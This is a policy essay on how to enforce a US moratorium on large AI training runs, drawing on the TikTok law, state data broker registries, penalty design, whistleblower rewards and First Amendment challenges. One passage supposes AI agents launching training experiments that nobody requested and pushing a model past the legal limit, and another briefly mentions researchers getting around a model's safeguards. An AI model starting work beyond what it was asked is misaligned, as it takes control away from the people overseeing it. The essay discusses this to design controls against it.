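*The TikTok ban that wasn't* (Rozenshtein, 2025) explains that Congress tried to make the law work with little help from the executive. Congress put the duty on the app stores and hosting companies that TikTok needed and set a penalty of $5,000 per user, which came to $850 billion for 170 million users. The law worked for about 12 hours. Apple and Google removed the app, its hosting companies cut it off, and TikTok went offline.

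That evening the hosting companies restored service, apparently because the incoming president's team had assured them that he would protect them. Trump took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The law allowed one extension of 90 days, if there was significant progress towards a sale. The White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* lists the orders he issued instead:

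| Order signed | No enforcement until |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 |
| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 |

Even after the first order, Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 13, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok* (2025). They restored it after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would face no penalties. OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026) reports that the law also required the Justice Department to investigate violations, but that the department took no public step to do so.

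TikTok closed a deal on January 22, 2026, a year and three days after the deadline. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX together hold 45% of the new American company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the legal maximum of 20%. Trump had already determined that the arrangement would satisfy the law. Two investors sued in March, arguing that it doesn't because ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and only licenses it to the new company, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026).

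*Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* shows how hard it is for outsiders to force a president to enforce a law. The plaintiffs say they lost money because they hold shares in TikTok's competitors, Alphabet and Meta. The government replies that they sued too late and that shareholders can't sue over an injury to their company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on the case (2026) shows no ruling on either point by mid-November.

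The TikTok law is the most worrying precedent for a moratorium. It passed with large majorities, the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously, and it had a fixed start date and an enormous penalty, but Trump still suspended it for a year. He has called warnings about AI a hoax, so he would probably do the same to a moratorium passed over his veto. Non-enforcement would also be harder to notice. Everyone could see that TikTok was back, but if the Justice Department ignored illegal training runs, the public might never learn of them.

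The law's weakness was that only the attorney general could enforce it. Trump's September order described any attempt by states or private parties to do so as "an encroachment on the powers of the Executive". A moratorium should expressly give state attorneys general the power to sue, and perhaps rival developers too. A rival that had obeyed the ban could sue for its own losses, which would avoid the government's objection to the shareholders. Rivals might abuse such suits to obtain one another's secrets, so a judge would have to control what they saw.

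The penalty had some effect, since it kept Apple and Google complying for more than three weeks after the president had told them not to worry about enforcement. Rozenshtein notes that the companies could still face huge liability if a later administration took a different view. The government generally has five years to sue for civil penalties, so a president who takes office in January 2029 could still pursue violations from 2025. A drafter could strengthen that threat by giving the government ten years to sue and stating that an official's promise of non-enforcement is not a defense.

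## What data broker laws show about finding violators

Regulators of data brokers often don't know which companies to investigate, unlike the regulators who pursued Facebook and OpenAI. A data broker sells personal data about people it has no direct relationship with, so most of those people have never heard of it and can't complain about it. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Registered Data Brokers in the United States* (2021) describes a list of 180 brokers the advocacy group had compiled before Vermont and California passed registration laws. By 2025, the group's combined database of state registrations had more than 750 brokers.

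The enforcer of a training moratorium would already know the leading AI laboratories. But if the threshold has to fall as training methods improve, the law will also cover developers the enforcer has never heard of, and it will have the same problem finding them that regulators have finding data brokers.

### Four states make lists

Vermont passed the first data broker registration law in 2018. Starting in 2019, it mainly required brokers to give the state their names and some facts about their business every year, and it did little to restrict the trade. California passed a similar law in 2019, and Texas and Oregon followed in 2023.

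| State | Year passed | Original fine for not registering |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 2018 | $50 a day, up to $10,000 a year |
| California | 2019 | $100 a day, raised to $200 in 2023 |
| Texas | 2023 | At least $100 a day, with a limit of $10,000 a year |
| Oregon | 2023 | Up to $500 a day, with a limit of $10,000 a year |

A registration offense is easy to prove. The regulator has to show that the company sold the kind of data the law covers and didn't register, but doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. A moratorium that required notice before any training run above 10^24 operations would have the same advantage.

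California kept its registry for six years before brokers had to obey deletion requests sent through the state. A moratorium can't wait that long, but if developers had to register even two or three months before the ban began, inspectors would have a list of addresses on the first day. The Sanders-Casar pause would start at once, so its enforcer would have to build the list after companies were supposed to have stopped. Congress could also pass a separate registration law sooner, since registering costs companies very little.

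Many brokers didn't register. In 2025 Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compared the state lists to find companies that had registered in one state but not in another (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*). EFF counted 291 missing in California, 524 in Texas, 475 in Oregon and 309 in Vermont.

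Some of these companies had a lawful reason for not registering in a state. Texas, for example, covers only brokers that get more than half their revenue from data they didn't collect directly, or that earn money from such data on more than 50,000 people. Even so, five years after California's list opened, nearly two-fifths of the companies in the comparison were missing from it. The comparison also leaves out companies that had registered nowhere.

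The two groups did this by comparing public lists, which any of the four states could have done itself. The equivalent for AI is to compare developers' filings with chip sales and cloud bills.

### One request to every broker

California's Delete Act, signed in October 2023, moved the state's data broker registry from the attorney general to the California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, according to National Law Review. It also ordered the agency to build a system that would let residents tell every registered broker to delete their data with one request. Before that, residents had to find and write to each broker. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* reports that most brokers had received few such requests.

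The system, called DROP, opened to residents on January 1, 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on August 1. A resident proves that she lives in California and enters details such as her name, email address and phone number, which DROP converts into scrambled codes. Each broker converts its own records the same way, looks for matches, deletes what it holds on those people and reports the result. Brokers must check for new requests at least every 45 days. From January 2027, they will have 30 days to process them, according to National Law Review's *CALPRIVACY REMINDER—DROP Cycle 1 Deadline Approaching* (2026).

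About 242,000 people signed up for California's data broker tool in the first eight weeks. The total reached half a million by late August (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Data Broker Tool Sign-Ups Hit 500K As Deletions Begin*) and passed 600,000 in November, about 1.5% of the state's population.

The compliance figures look excellent. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that by early October, at least one broker had deleted data on 99% of users, and 100 or more brokers had done so for 70%. By late November, the average was more than 200 deletions per user, or over 120 million in total.

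But the brokers supply these numbers themselves. *The Fine Print* (Tobin, 2026) explains that a broker answers each request with one of four codes, such as "Record deleted" or "Record not found". A broker can truthfully report "Record deleted" and still hold exempt data and backup copies. A broker that falsely reported "Record not found" would be hard to catch, because the person who made the request can't see its database.

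Independent audits are supposed to deal with this. Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* (2026) describes the rules CalPrivacy proposed on November 13. Auditors would have to test the deletion systems and interview the people who run them, rather than rely primarily on management's word as PwC did at Facebook. An executive would have to certify under penalty of perjury that nobody had tried to influence the audit.

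Those rules would also be good for auditing AI companies, but the timetable is too slow. Existing brokers would have until November 1, 2028, to complete their first audits, 27 months after the duty to delete began. A two-year moratorium that started when that duty did would have ended by then. California has more than 650 brokers to audit, whereas an AI regulator could begin with a few dozen developers and audit the largest every month.

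### Companies that define themselves

Companies decide for themselves whether they are data brokers, and some get it wrong by mistake. The financial information company S&P Global went unregistered for 313 days, which Barnes & Thornburg's *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* attributes to an administrative error. ROR Partners, a Nevada marketing firm that built lists of likely customers for gyms and wellness brands, may never have thought of itself as a broker.

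Registered brokers also make mistakes on the registration form, which asks what kinds of data they collect and whether they sold any to foreign actors or to developers of generative AI. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that a wrong answer costs $200 for each day it stays in the registry, even if the mistake was honest.

In June 2026 the agency enforced this against WINR Data, apparently an Australian company, and two related firms, Clarivate and Decision Resources. According to Mondaq's *DROP Is Now Live* (2026), all three had reported selling or sharing data with foreign actors when they had not. WINR paid $12,200 and the others paid $10,800 each.

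A moratorium would depend on similar declarations, since a developer would have to state the planned size of its training run. Small civil fines for careless filings make sense, because a regulator that had to prove intent every time would rarely act. But a moratorium should not copy California's treatment of mistakes that make a company look worse. A developer that is unsure whether its run will reach 10^24 operations should file, but the risk of a fine for guessing too high would discourage it. Prison should be only for people who knowingly file false figures.

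### What the fines cost

CalPrivacy announced its first cases against unregistered brokers in November 2024. Cybba, an advertising company that it fined in August 2026, was the fourteenth, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California's DROP Era Enforcement Begins* (2026). These are some of the larger fines:

| Company | Based in | Fine | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocateSmarter | Iowa | $116,490 | Registered late; asked for partial Social Security numbers from people opting out |
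| S&P Global | New York | $62,600 | Did not register |
| ROR Partners | Nevada | $56,600 | Did not register |
| Cybba | Massachusetts | $52,400 | Registered late |
| SalesIntel | Virginia | $36,400 | Registered late |

The LocateSmarter figure is from CalPrivacy (2026), and those for Cybba and SalesIntel are from Mondaq's *California Data Broker Developments* (2026).

At $200 a day, a company that doesn't register for a full year owes $73,000. S&P Global has revenue of more than $14 billion a year, so it takes in the $62,600 it was fined in a little over two minutes. It presumably registered mainly because it wants to obey the law, not because of the fine.

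The financial case for registering is weaker for a small broker that doesn't care about obeying the law. Registration for 2027 costs $9,500. A broker that skips it and gets caught a year later owes the $73,000 plus the unpaid fee, so it would expect to save money by not registering if it thought its chance of getting caught was below about 12%. That chance appears to be around 5%, based on 14 penalties in 21 months and 291 companies missing from the list in 2025, though some of those companies weren't covered and others came forward on their own.

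Background Alert's case shows the same weakness. This California company sold profiles of people compiled from billions of public records, and had advertised that it could dig up "scary" amounts of information. It failed to register between February 1 and October 8, 2024. CalPrivacy's *Background Alert, Inc* (2025) reports that a February 2025 settlement required the company to stop brokering data for three years or pay $50,000. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Shuts Broker for Registry Failure* (2025) reports that the agency had never tried to shut down a business for failing to register until then.

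A three-year shutdown is a severe penalty for failing to register, but the company would have owed only $50,000 for defying the order. That is exactly the ordinary fine for 250 unregistered days, so defiance carried no extra charge. A broker earning more than $17,000 a year would have done better to keep trading and pay, unless it expected the agency to impose a harsher penalty later. An order to stop training an AI model would need a far larger financial penalty for defiance.

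Since August 2026, California has had a much stronger penalty. A broker that fails to delete data owes $200 per request per day, so ignoring 10,000 valid requests for 30 days could cost $60 million. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists no fine of this kind yet, but brokers had until October 29 to finish their first round of deletions.

A fine per request suits AI better than a fine per day. A leading laboratory could pass 10^25 operations in a day or two, so a daily fine would be lowest for the developer that trained fastest.

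### A specialist agency and distant companies

California's registry grew from 459 brokers in spring 2025 to more than 575 in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* (2026). By October it had more than 650. The fines probably explain part of this growth, along with publicity for DROP and the agency's broad reading of who counts as a broker.

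It helps that CalPrivacy works only on privacy. In November 2025 it set up a Data Broker Enforcement Strike Force to find companies missing from the registry. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*, brokers had asked the agency to limit enforcement in DROP's first year. But it announced two fines within two weeks of the August start. Registration fees pay for the registry and DROP, and at $9,500 each, 650 brokers would bring in about $6.2 million a year.

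A general law enforcement office can also do some of this work. In 2024 the Texas attorney general wrote to more than 100 companies that appeared to have broken the state's registration law. The argument for a specialist is that it will still be looking for violators a year later, when a general office may have moved on. Even so, CalPrivacy wants more help from insiders. IAPP's *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement* reports that the agency has highlighted a proposed state law to protect and encourage whistleblowers.

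All five companies in the table of fines are based outside California, so a regulator can fine companies outside its own state. But all five do business in the United States, and a company that wants to keep selling there has good reason to settle rather than fight a $50,000 fine. A foreign AI developer with no American customers, chips or staff could ignore the regulator's letter.

### Federal limits by number of people

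In April 2024, Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which bars data brokers from giving sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The FTC can seek penalties for a first violation. But the act didn't create a national registry of brokers, so the FTC has to piece together a list from state records and its own investigations.

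The Justice Department's bulk data rule, in force since April 2025, is closer to a training moratorium because it sets its limits as quantities. It restricts or forbids deals that would give certain foreign countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to data on more than a set number of Americans:

| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
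| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as names with device numbers | 100,000 people |

A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum that Sanders and Casar propose. A seller can count the people in a database before agreeing to a deal, just as a developer can calculate the size of a training run before starting it. This makes a long sentence easier to defend than it would be under a law based on what a model might be able to do.

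The limits are lowest for the most sensitive data. Biden's executive order on AI similarly set a general threshold of 10^26 operations but a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A moratorium could also set lower thresholds for models trained on sensitive data.

The rule also adds up all deals between the same two parties over 12 months, so a broker can't avoid it by selling the same buyer 90,000 records in January and 90,000 more in June. The broker could still try splitting the sale among several buyers, and the department would then have to prove deliberate evasion. A moratorium avoids this problem if it counts every operation used on a model, whoever performs it.

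The rule also requires an American company that turns down a forbidden offer to buy data to report the offer to the department. A moratorium would do well to borrow this duty. If cloud companies had to report customers they had refused, the regulator would learn who was looking for chips, including developers abroad that it couldn't punish directly.

Lori Trahan, who now leads the FRONTIER Act, tried to give the FTC a list of data brokers, which it lacks. Her federal DELETE Act of 2022, sponsored with Republican Senator Bill Cassidy and Democratic Senator Jon Ossoff, would have required brokers to register with the FTC and obey deletion requests sent through a single national system. The sponsors tried again in 2023, but Congress never passed the bill.

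### Large laboratories and small developers

A regulator wouldn't need a registry to find OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few other companies of that size. Their filings would still be useful, because a company that has declared a planned total can't easily claim later that it lost count. Fines as small as California's wouldn't deter these companies, but the regulator could audit them far more often than CalPrivacy will audit brokers.

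Smaller developers are much more like data brokers. Some won't know that the law covers them, particularly banks or hospitals that train models for their own use. The regulator should make registration cheap and simple, publicize it widely, and employ staff solely to look for companies that haven't registered. A $50,000 fine would matter to many of these developers, so California's approach could work reasonably well for them.

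The list would still miss some developers, and gaps are more serious for a moratorium than for a deletion law. A woman is better off if 60% of brokers delete her data, but a training ban fails if 99 small developers obey it and the hundredth builds a dangerous model. This risk is tolerable for a year or two at a threshold of 10^25 operations, because an unlisted developer is probably well behind the leaders. It is much harder to accept at 10^24, since 100 H100 chips could complete a forbidden run in under ten months.

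A drafter who expects to lower the threshold should therefore start registration well below it, so that smaller developers are already listed when the ban reaches them. Registering everyone who trains above 10^24 operations would be enough for the first reduction. Preparing for a ban at 10^24 would mean registering developers from about 10^23, which ten H100s can reach in the same ten months. The list would then include many university laboratories and start-ups that will never come near the limit.

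## Giving the law an enforcer and penalties that deter

A list of developers is useful only to an agency with the power to act on it. The department meant to enforce the Sanders-Casar pause would not exist on the pause's first day, and setting it up could take a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau opened a year later and got its first director only in January 2012, after Senate Republicans had blocked the nominee. A leading laboratory could pass 10^25 operations in 32 hours, so the statute has to name an existing agency to enforce the pause until the new department is ready.

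### Who could enforce it on the first day

| Candidate | What it could use at once | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Prosecutors, FBI agents, search warrants | No AI inspectors |
| Commerce Department | Export-control agents, the AI testers at CAISI | Few AI staff |
| Energy Department | National laboratories, supercomputers, staff cleared for secret work | Promotes AI as well |
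| Homeland Security Department | Experts in responding to hacks | Little experience of measuring training runs |
| New AI department | Nothing | Doesn't exist yet |

Commerce looks like the best interim choice. It already controls exports of AI chips, and in June 2026 it showed it could act quickly against a frontier model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Commerce lifted the controls later that month.

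That episode needed no new law, but policing a moratorium would be harder. Any customer could see whether the models were still available, whereas Commerce would need inspectors to see a training run. CAISI's $10 million budget wouldn't pay for many inspectors, so the moratorium should come with its own funding.

Choosing Commerce would also simplify the handover if Congress later passed the FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE AI proposal, since the new regulator would be in the same department. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give a new under secretary 180 days to write the main rules. A moratorium has to apply sooner than that, so its definitions should work without any implementing rules.

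The Department of Energy has better laboratories than Commerce, and Sanders's data center bill would give the department inspection and subpoena powers. But its laboratories develop AI and work with the companies they would have to police. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Energy could lend Commerce its engineers without taking charge of enforcement.

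Another possible enforcer is a private watchdog like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House might create a similar body for frontier models. Such a body could hire quickly and pay engineers well. But FINRA oversees thousands of firms, while an AI version would depend for its money and expertise on the handful of companies that a moratorium would stop.

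### The powers an enforcer needs

Suppose an engineer tells the Commerce Department that her employer has started an illegal training run. If the company has registered its data centers, the agency knows where to send inspectors. The inspectors need a legal right to enter and read the job logs, and the agency needs the power to subpoena records held elsewhere, such as the cloud provider's bills.

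Companies routinely delete old logs and partly trained models to save space. The statute should therefore require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^24 operations to keep both from the first day of training, whether or not the company is under investigation. If the duty began only when the agency sent a letter, it would come too late for anything the company had already deleted.

Even a fast judge may not stop a 32-hour run in time. The agency should be able to order a halt itself for, say, 72 hours, while the Justice Department asks a court for a longer one. The halt should bind the data center's operator as well as the developer. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to a California Assembly analysis. A moratorium should include the same requirement,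 since an order to stop does little if the operator can't carry it out.

A company that won in court would still have lost some time on expensive chips. The law could compensate it for a mistaken halt, which would also discourage the agency from acting on weak tips.

### Five kinds of penalty

Drafters can choose from several sanctions in the bills, which differ in who bears the penalty and in how much the government should have to prove about the violator's state of mind.

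| Sanction | What the government should have to prove | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | That the run exceeded the limit | The company and its shareholders |
| Forfeiture of the model and chips | The same for the model; for rented chips, that their owner knew or should have known | The company, and sometimes its cloud provider |
| Loss of the right to operate | A knowing violation, or concealment | The company, its staff and its customers |
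| Ban from the industry | Recklessness | The people responsible |
| Prison | Recklessness at least | The people responsible |

Fines are the easiest penalty to impose, but the drafter has to say who imposes them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum. It doesn't say which official collects the fine, whether it applies to honest mistakes, or how a judge should choose a figure above the minimum. The first company to face such a fine would dispute all three points.

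The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders-Casar bill is at the other extreme. MeriTalk describes it as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The threat is believable against a start-up formed to break the law, but it is hard to imagine a prosecutor seeking it against Google or a judge agreeing, and Google's lawyers know that. The engineers of a dissolved company would also take their knowledge to other companies. Suspending a company's right to do large training runs for several years, while letting it serve existing customers, would be more useful.

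Prison sentences raise the question of who inside the company is responsible. The sponsors' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* compares the Act's 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But unlike building a nuclear weapon, breaking a training limit can result from a miscount, and the Sanders-Casar penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

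The criminal penalties may also not apply to executives during the pause if the clause covers only those at chartered companies. Reason, discussing the penalties, refers to policymakers at "federally chartered AI companies", but no company could get a charter until the new department existed to grant one. The drafter should use words that don't depend on a charter.

A simple solution is to require developers to name an officer in every filing who has authority over the run and certifies the planned total. Prison terms could apply to that officer and to anyone who knowingly ordered or hid an illegal run, but not to a junior engineer who ran a job that her manager had described as lawful.

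AI agents complicate this because they can start experiments that no person asked for. An agent can't go to prison, and its supervisor may not have known about the experiment. The law could require companies to install controls that stop any job before it takes a model past the limit, and fine them for any failure regardless of what anyone knew. An officer who knew the controls were missing or broken and let the agents continue would be reckless.

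### What a fine does to the sums

A company could train an illegal model with 10^26 operations in 180 days on about 16,000 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $140 million. A fine of $1 million for each of those days would total $180 million, or about 20 days of ordinary spending for a company that just meets the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion spending test for "very large" developers.

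What the model is worth matters more than what it cost. Companies don't publish the expected value of a single model, so suppose this one would earn $1 billion more than the computing cost. A company that meets the FRONTIER Act's lower spending test has spent at least that much on AI and presumably hopes to make it back. The expected fine is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine:

| | 30% chance of detection | 90% chance of detection |
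|---|---|---|
| Expected fine | $54 million | $162 million |
| Expected gain if the company keeps the model | $946 million | $838 million |
| Fine that would cancel the gain | $3.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| The same fine per day of the run | $18.5 million | $6.2 million |
| Expected gain if the company also loses the model | $604 million | a loss of $188 million |

If the only penalty is a $180 million fine, the company has a financial incentive to break the law even if it is almost certain to get caught. The fine works as a permit fee, much as investors treated Facebook's $5 billion penalty as an affordable expense.

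The last row assumes that the regulator seizes the model before the model earns anything, so a company that is caught loses the $140 million it spent as well as the $180 million fine. Seizing the model deters more than a modest increase in the fine would, but it makes this violation unprofitable only when the chance of detection is above about 76%. Deterrence therefore depends at least as much on the inspectors as on the penalties.

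Larger fines can work in this example. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security charge up to $2 million a day for not having the required shutdown controls and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Roll Call. At the higher rate, fines would reach $3.6 billion over 180 days, just enough to cancel the gain at a 30% chance of detection. Daily fines favor whoever trains fastest, so a moratorium could instead charge $40 million for every 10^24 operations over the limit. With a limit of 10^25 operations, the fine for this run would also be $3.6 billion, whether it takes six months or a week.

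No fine would deter a company that valued its next model highly enough. If its directors believed the model was worth $100 billion and the chance of detection was 30%, the fine would have to be $333 billion, which few companies could pay. People who think superintelligence will decide who dominates the economy may well value the model at more than $100 billion.

### What court orders and personal liability change

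A court order works on such a company because it stops the run. If a judge halts the example run on day 60, the company has spent about $47 million on computing and completed only a third of the training. Its directors can no longer weigh a fine against the value of a finished model, because the model won't be finished. Defying the order for the remaining 120 days would cost $2.4 billion at the Kill Switch Act's rate and make it easy for prosecutors to prove intent.

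Personal liability makes executives weigh the risk to themselves. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026), a software developer's blog post, contrasts the EU AI Act's maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, with 20 years in prison. A company can treat a fine as a business expense borne by its shareholders, but its chief executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally.

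Suppose an executive's shares would rise by $10 million if the illegal model succeeded. Detection doesn't guarantee conviction, because prosecutors have to prove recklessness beyond reasonable doubt. If half of detected cases end in conviction, a 30% chance of detection means a 15% chance of prison. Few people who are already rich would accept that risk for another $10 million, even if the usual sentence were three years instead of 20, but an executive who expects to change the course of history might.

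A ban from working in the industry is harsher than a fine but milder than prison. A ten-year ban would be very long in a field like AI, and a regulator could impose it without a criminal trial. The list of banned people would have to be public so that other companies didn't hire them by mistake.

### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

If a moratorium combined daily fines with the SEC's percentage rewards, which Scher suggests copying, whistleblowers would earn more by waiting to report. With a fine of $1 million a day and a 20% reward, an engineer who reported a banned training run on day 10 would earn $2 million, while one who waited until day 180, when the company would already have the model, would earn $36 million.

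The reward should be largest for the earliest report. A moratorium could set a fixed reward of $10 million for information that stops a training run before it reaches the limit, and $2 million once the run has passed the limit. Stopping a run early may leave no fine from which to pay the reward, so the money should come from registration fees or an appropriation.

Most whistleblowers probably care more about keeping their careers than about a reward. S. 1792, a Senate bill summarized by Congress Docket, would forbid employers to retaliate against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or "AI violations". These violations include breaking any federal law on AI development, so the bill would not need amending to cover a moratorium. They also include failing to respond to substantial AI dangers to public safety, which would help an engineer who sees something alarming but can't tell whether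 it is illegal.

The moratorium should also void any confidentiality agreement that would stop an employee from reporting a violation, and let employees report to a state attorney general or a congressional committee as well as to Commerce. A tip to Commerce alone achieves nothing if the department has decided not to enforce the law. People who took part in an illegal run are often the best witnesses, so the first to come forward should get immunity, unless that person ordered the run.

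### Letting states and private parties sue

State attorneys general are the most useful second enforcer. They have their own lawyers and budgets, and the president can't dismiss them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let them opt in to receive developers' reports and federal referrals. A moratorium should also let them ask a federal court to halt a training run.

Some Republicans have accepted this kind of enforcement. Jones Walker's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) describes a proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs sue AI developers over defective products. In exchange, it would displace some state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat floated a draft in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

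Product liability suits require an injury, so a moratorium should let states and law-abiding rivals sue over a breach even if no one has been hurt. Sending every case to a single federal court would address most of the objection companies will raise, which is that 50 attorneys general could each interpret the same limit differently.

### Writing for a president who doesn't want to enforce it

The Trump administration supports some controls on AI. It used export controls on Anthropic's models, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. But a moratorium would be a law that Trump had tried to stop, and he could suspend its enforcement, as he did with the TikTok law.

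Federal courts rarely order the government to prosecute anyone, but they are more willing to order an agency to take a specific action that Congress has required by a certain date. "Commerce shall enforce this Act" is therefore a weak duty. "Commerce shall inspect every registered site above 10,000 H100 equivalents by March 31 and every 30 days after that" is much stronger, because a judge can see whether the inspections happened.

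Some provisions can work without the agency's help. The ban and its threshold should take effect automatically, and developers should send copies of their filings to the state attorneys general and GAO. Chip sellers and cloud companies should have their own duty to refuse service to unregistered training runs, with penalties that a later administration could still collect.

To make neglect harder to hide, the law could require Commerce to publish the number of inspections each month and give written reasons for closing any case. A president can ignore an embarrassing report, but Congress can use it when setting the department's budget or considering the president's nominees.

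A president can also pardon federal crimes, so the threat of prison is weakest when the president is on the violator's side. A pardon can't cancel the damages a company owes to a rival, which is another reason not to rely on the criminal penalties alone.

Finally, the law should state that it does not take away any existing powers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably have made it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. A moratorium could accidentally have the same effect if a court decided that its procedures had replaced the export controls Commerce used in June.

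### The case against harsh penalties

Severe penalties can deter legal training runs. A university that planned a run of 8 × 10^24 operations, legal under a limit of 10^25, might cancel it because its lawyers couldn't rule out a counting error. They can also make everyone less safe by discouraging people from reporting violations. An engineer who finds that an automated job ran past the limit overnight might delete the logs if reporting it could destroy the company.

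Most lawful research is far below the limit, so few universities should be frightened of prosecution. To reduce that number further, the law should give immunity to any developer that files its plan, stays within the declared total and counts operations by the official method, even if the method later turns out to be wrong. Commerce could also give binding answers to questions within ten days.

Aviation has a good way to encourage people to report accidental violations. American pilots who break a rule by accident can generally avoid a penalty if they report it to a NASA-run program within ten days. A moratorium could similarly waive fines for a company that accidentally exceeds the training limit, provided it stops at once, reports the overrun within 24 hours and seals the weights. Sealing the weights is essential because otherwise companies would exceed the limit deliberately, call it an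 accident and keep the models. Concealing an overrun should bring a much heavier penalty than the overrun itself, so that engineers who see one in the logs have a good reason to report it.

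## Drafting for the court challenge

Developers would probably sue before a moratorium took effect and ask a judge to suspend it during the case. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* describes a similar request, which xAI made against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. xAI waited nearly three months to ask a federal court to block the law, and did so three days before it took effect. In September 2026 the judge refused, mainly because of the delay, and did not consider whether the law was constitutional. A company facing a training ban is unlikely to wait that long.

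A year-long injunction could use up most of a short moratorium. To save time, the statute can send every constitutional challenge straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as the TikTok law did.

The statute should also specify who will defend it in court. The Justice Department normally defends federal laws, but in 2011 it stopped defending the Defense of Marriage Act, and House Republicans had to hire a lawyer to do so. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump's Justice Department has already sided with a developer against a regulator by filing in support of xAI in the Minnesota case. If state attorneys general can enforce the moratorium, they should also have the right to defend it.

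### Whether training a model is speech

Courts apply two main tests under the First Amendment. A law that restricts speech because of its content must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass this test. A law that targets conduct and burdens speech only as a side effect must serve an important interest and fit that interest reasonably well. Congress would have a good chance of defending a moratorium under the second test but a much worse one under the first.

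The closest precedents are about encryption software, which the government regulated as a weapon in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written as a student. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that opinion and never replaced it, so it is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but told judges to consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

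In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which nobody can read. A limit on operations fits this distinction well because anyone could still write, publish and teach a training program of any size, but couldn't run it past 10^25 operations.

A developer would answer with *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. Vermont had restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescription records for drug marketing. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck the law down, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech. Training turns text into a model that writes more text, so a company can argue that training creates information too. In 1983 the Court also struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper newspapers use, and the company could compare chips to those supplies.

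The government would reply that both laws singled out particular groups. Vermont let researchers use records that drug marketers couldn't use, and Minnesota taxed a few large newspapers. A moratorium would apply to every model above the limit, regardless of subject or viewpoint. The government probably has the better argument, although a limit of 10^25 operations would also affect fairly few companies.

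Some scholars think developers have a stronger claim. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, compares choosing training data and guardrails to editing, which the Supreme Court protected for social media sites in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, relies on *303 Creative*, in which a web designer won the right not to make wedding sites for same-sex couples. On this view, Anthropic expresses values when it makes its Claude models, so the Pentagon could not force it to build one that accepted mass surveillance. These are good arguments against a government that dictates a model's values, but a moratorium would let developers give a smaller model any values they liked.

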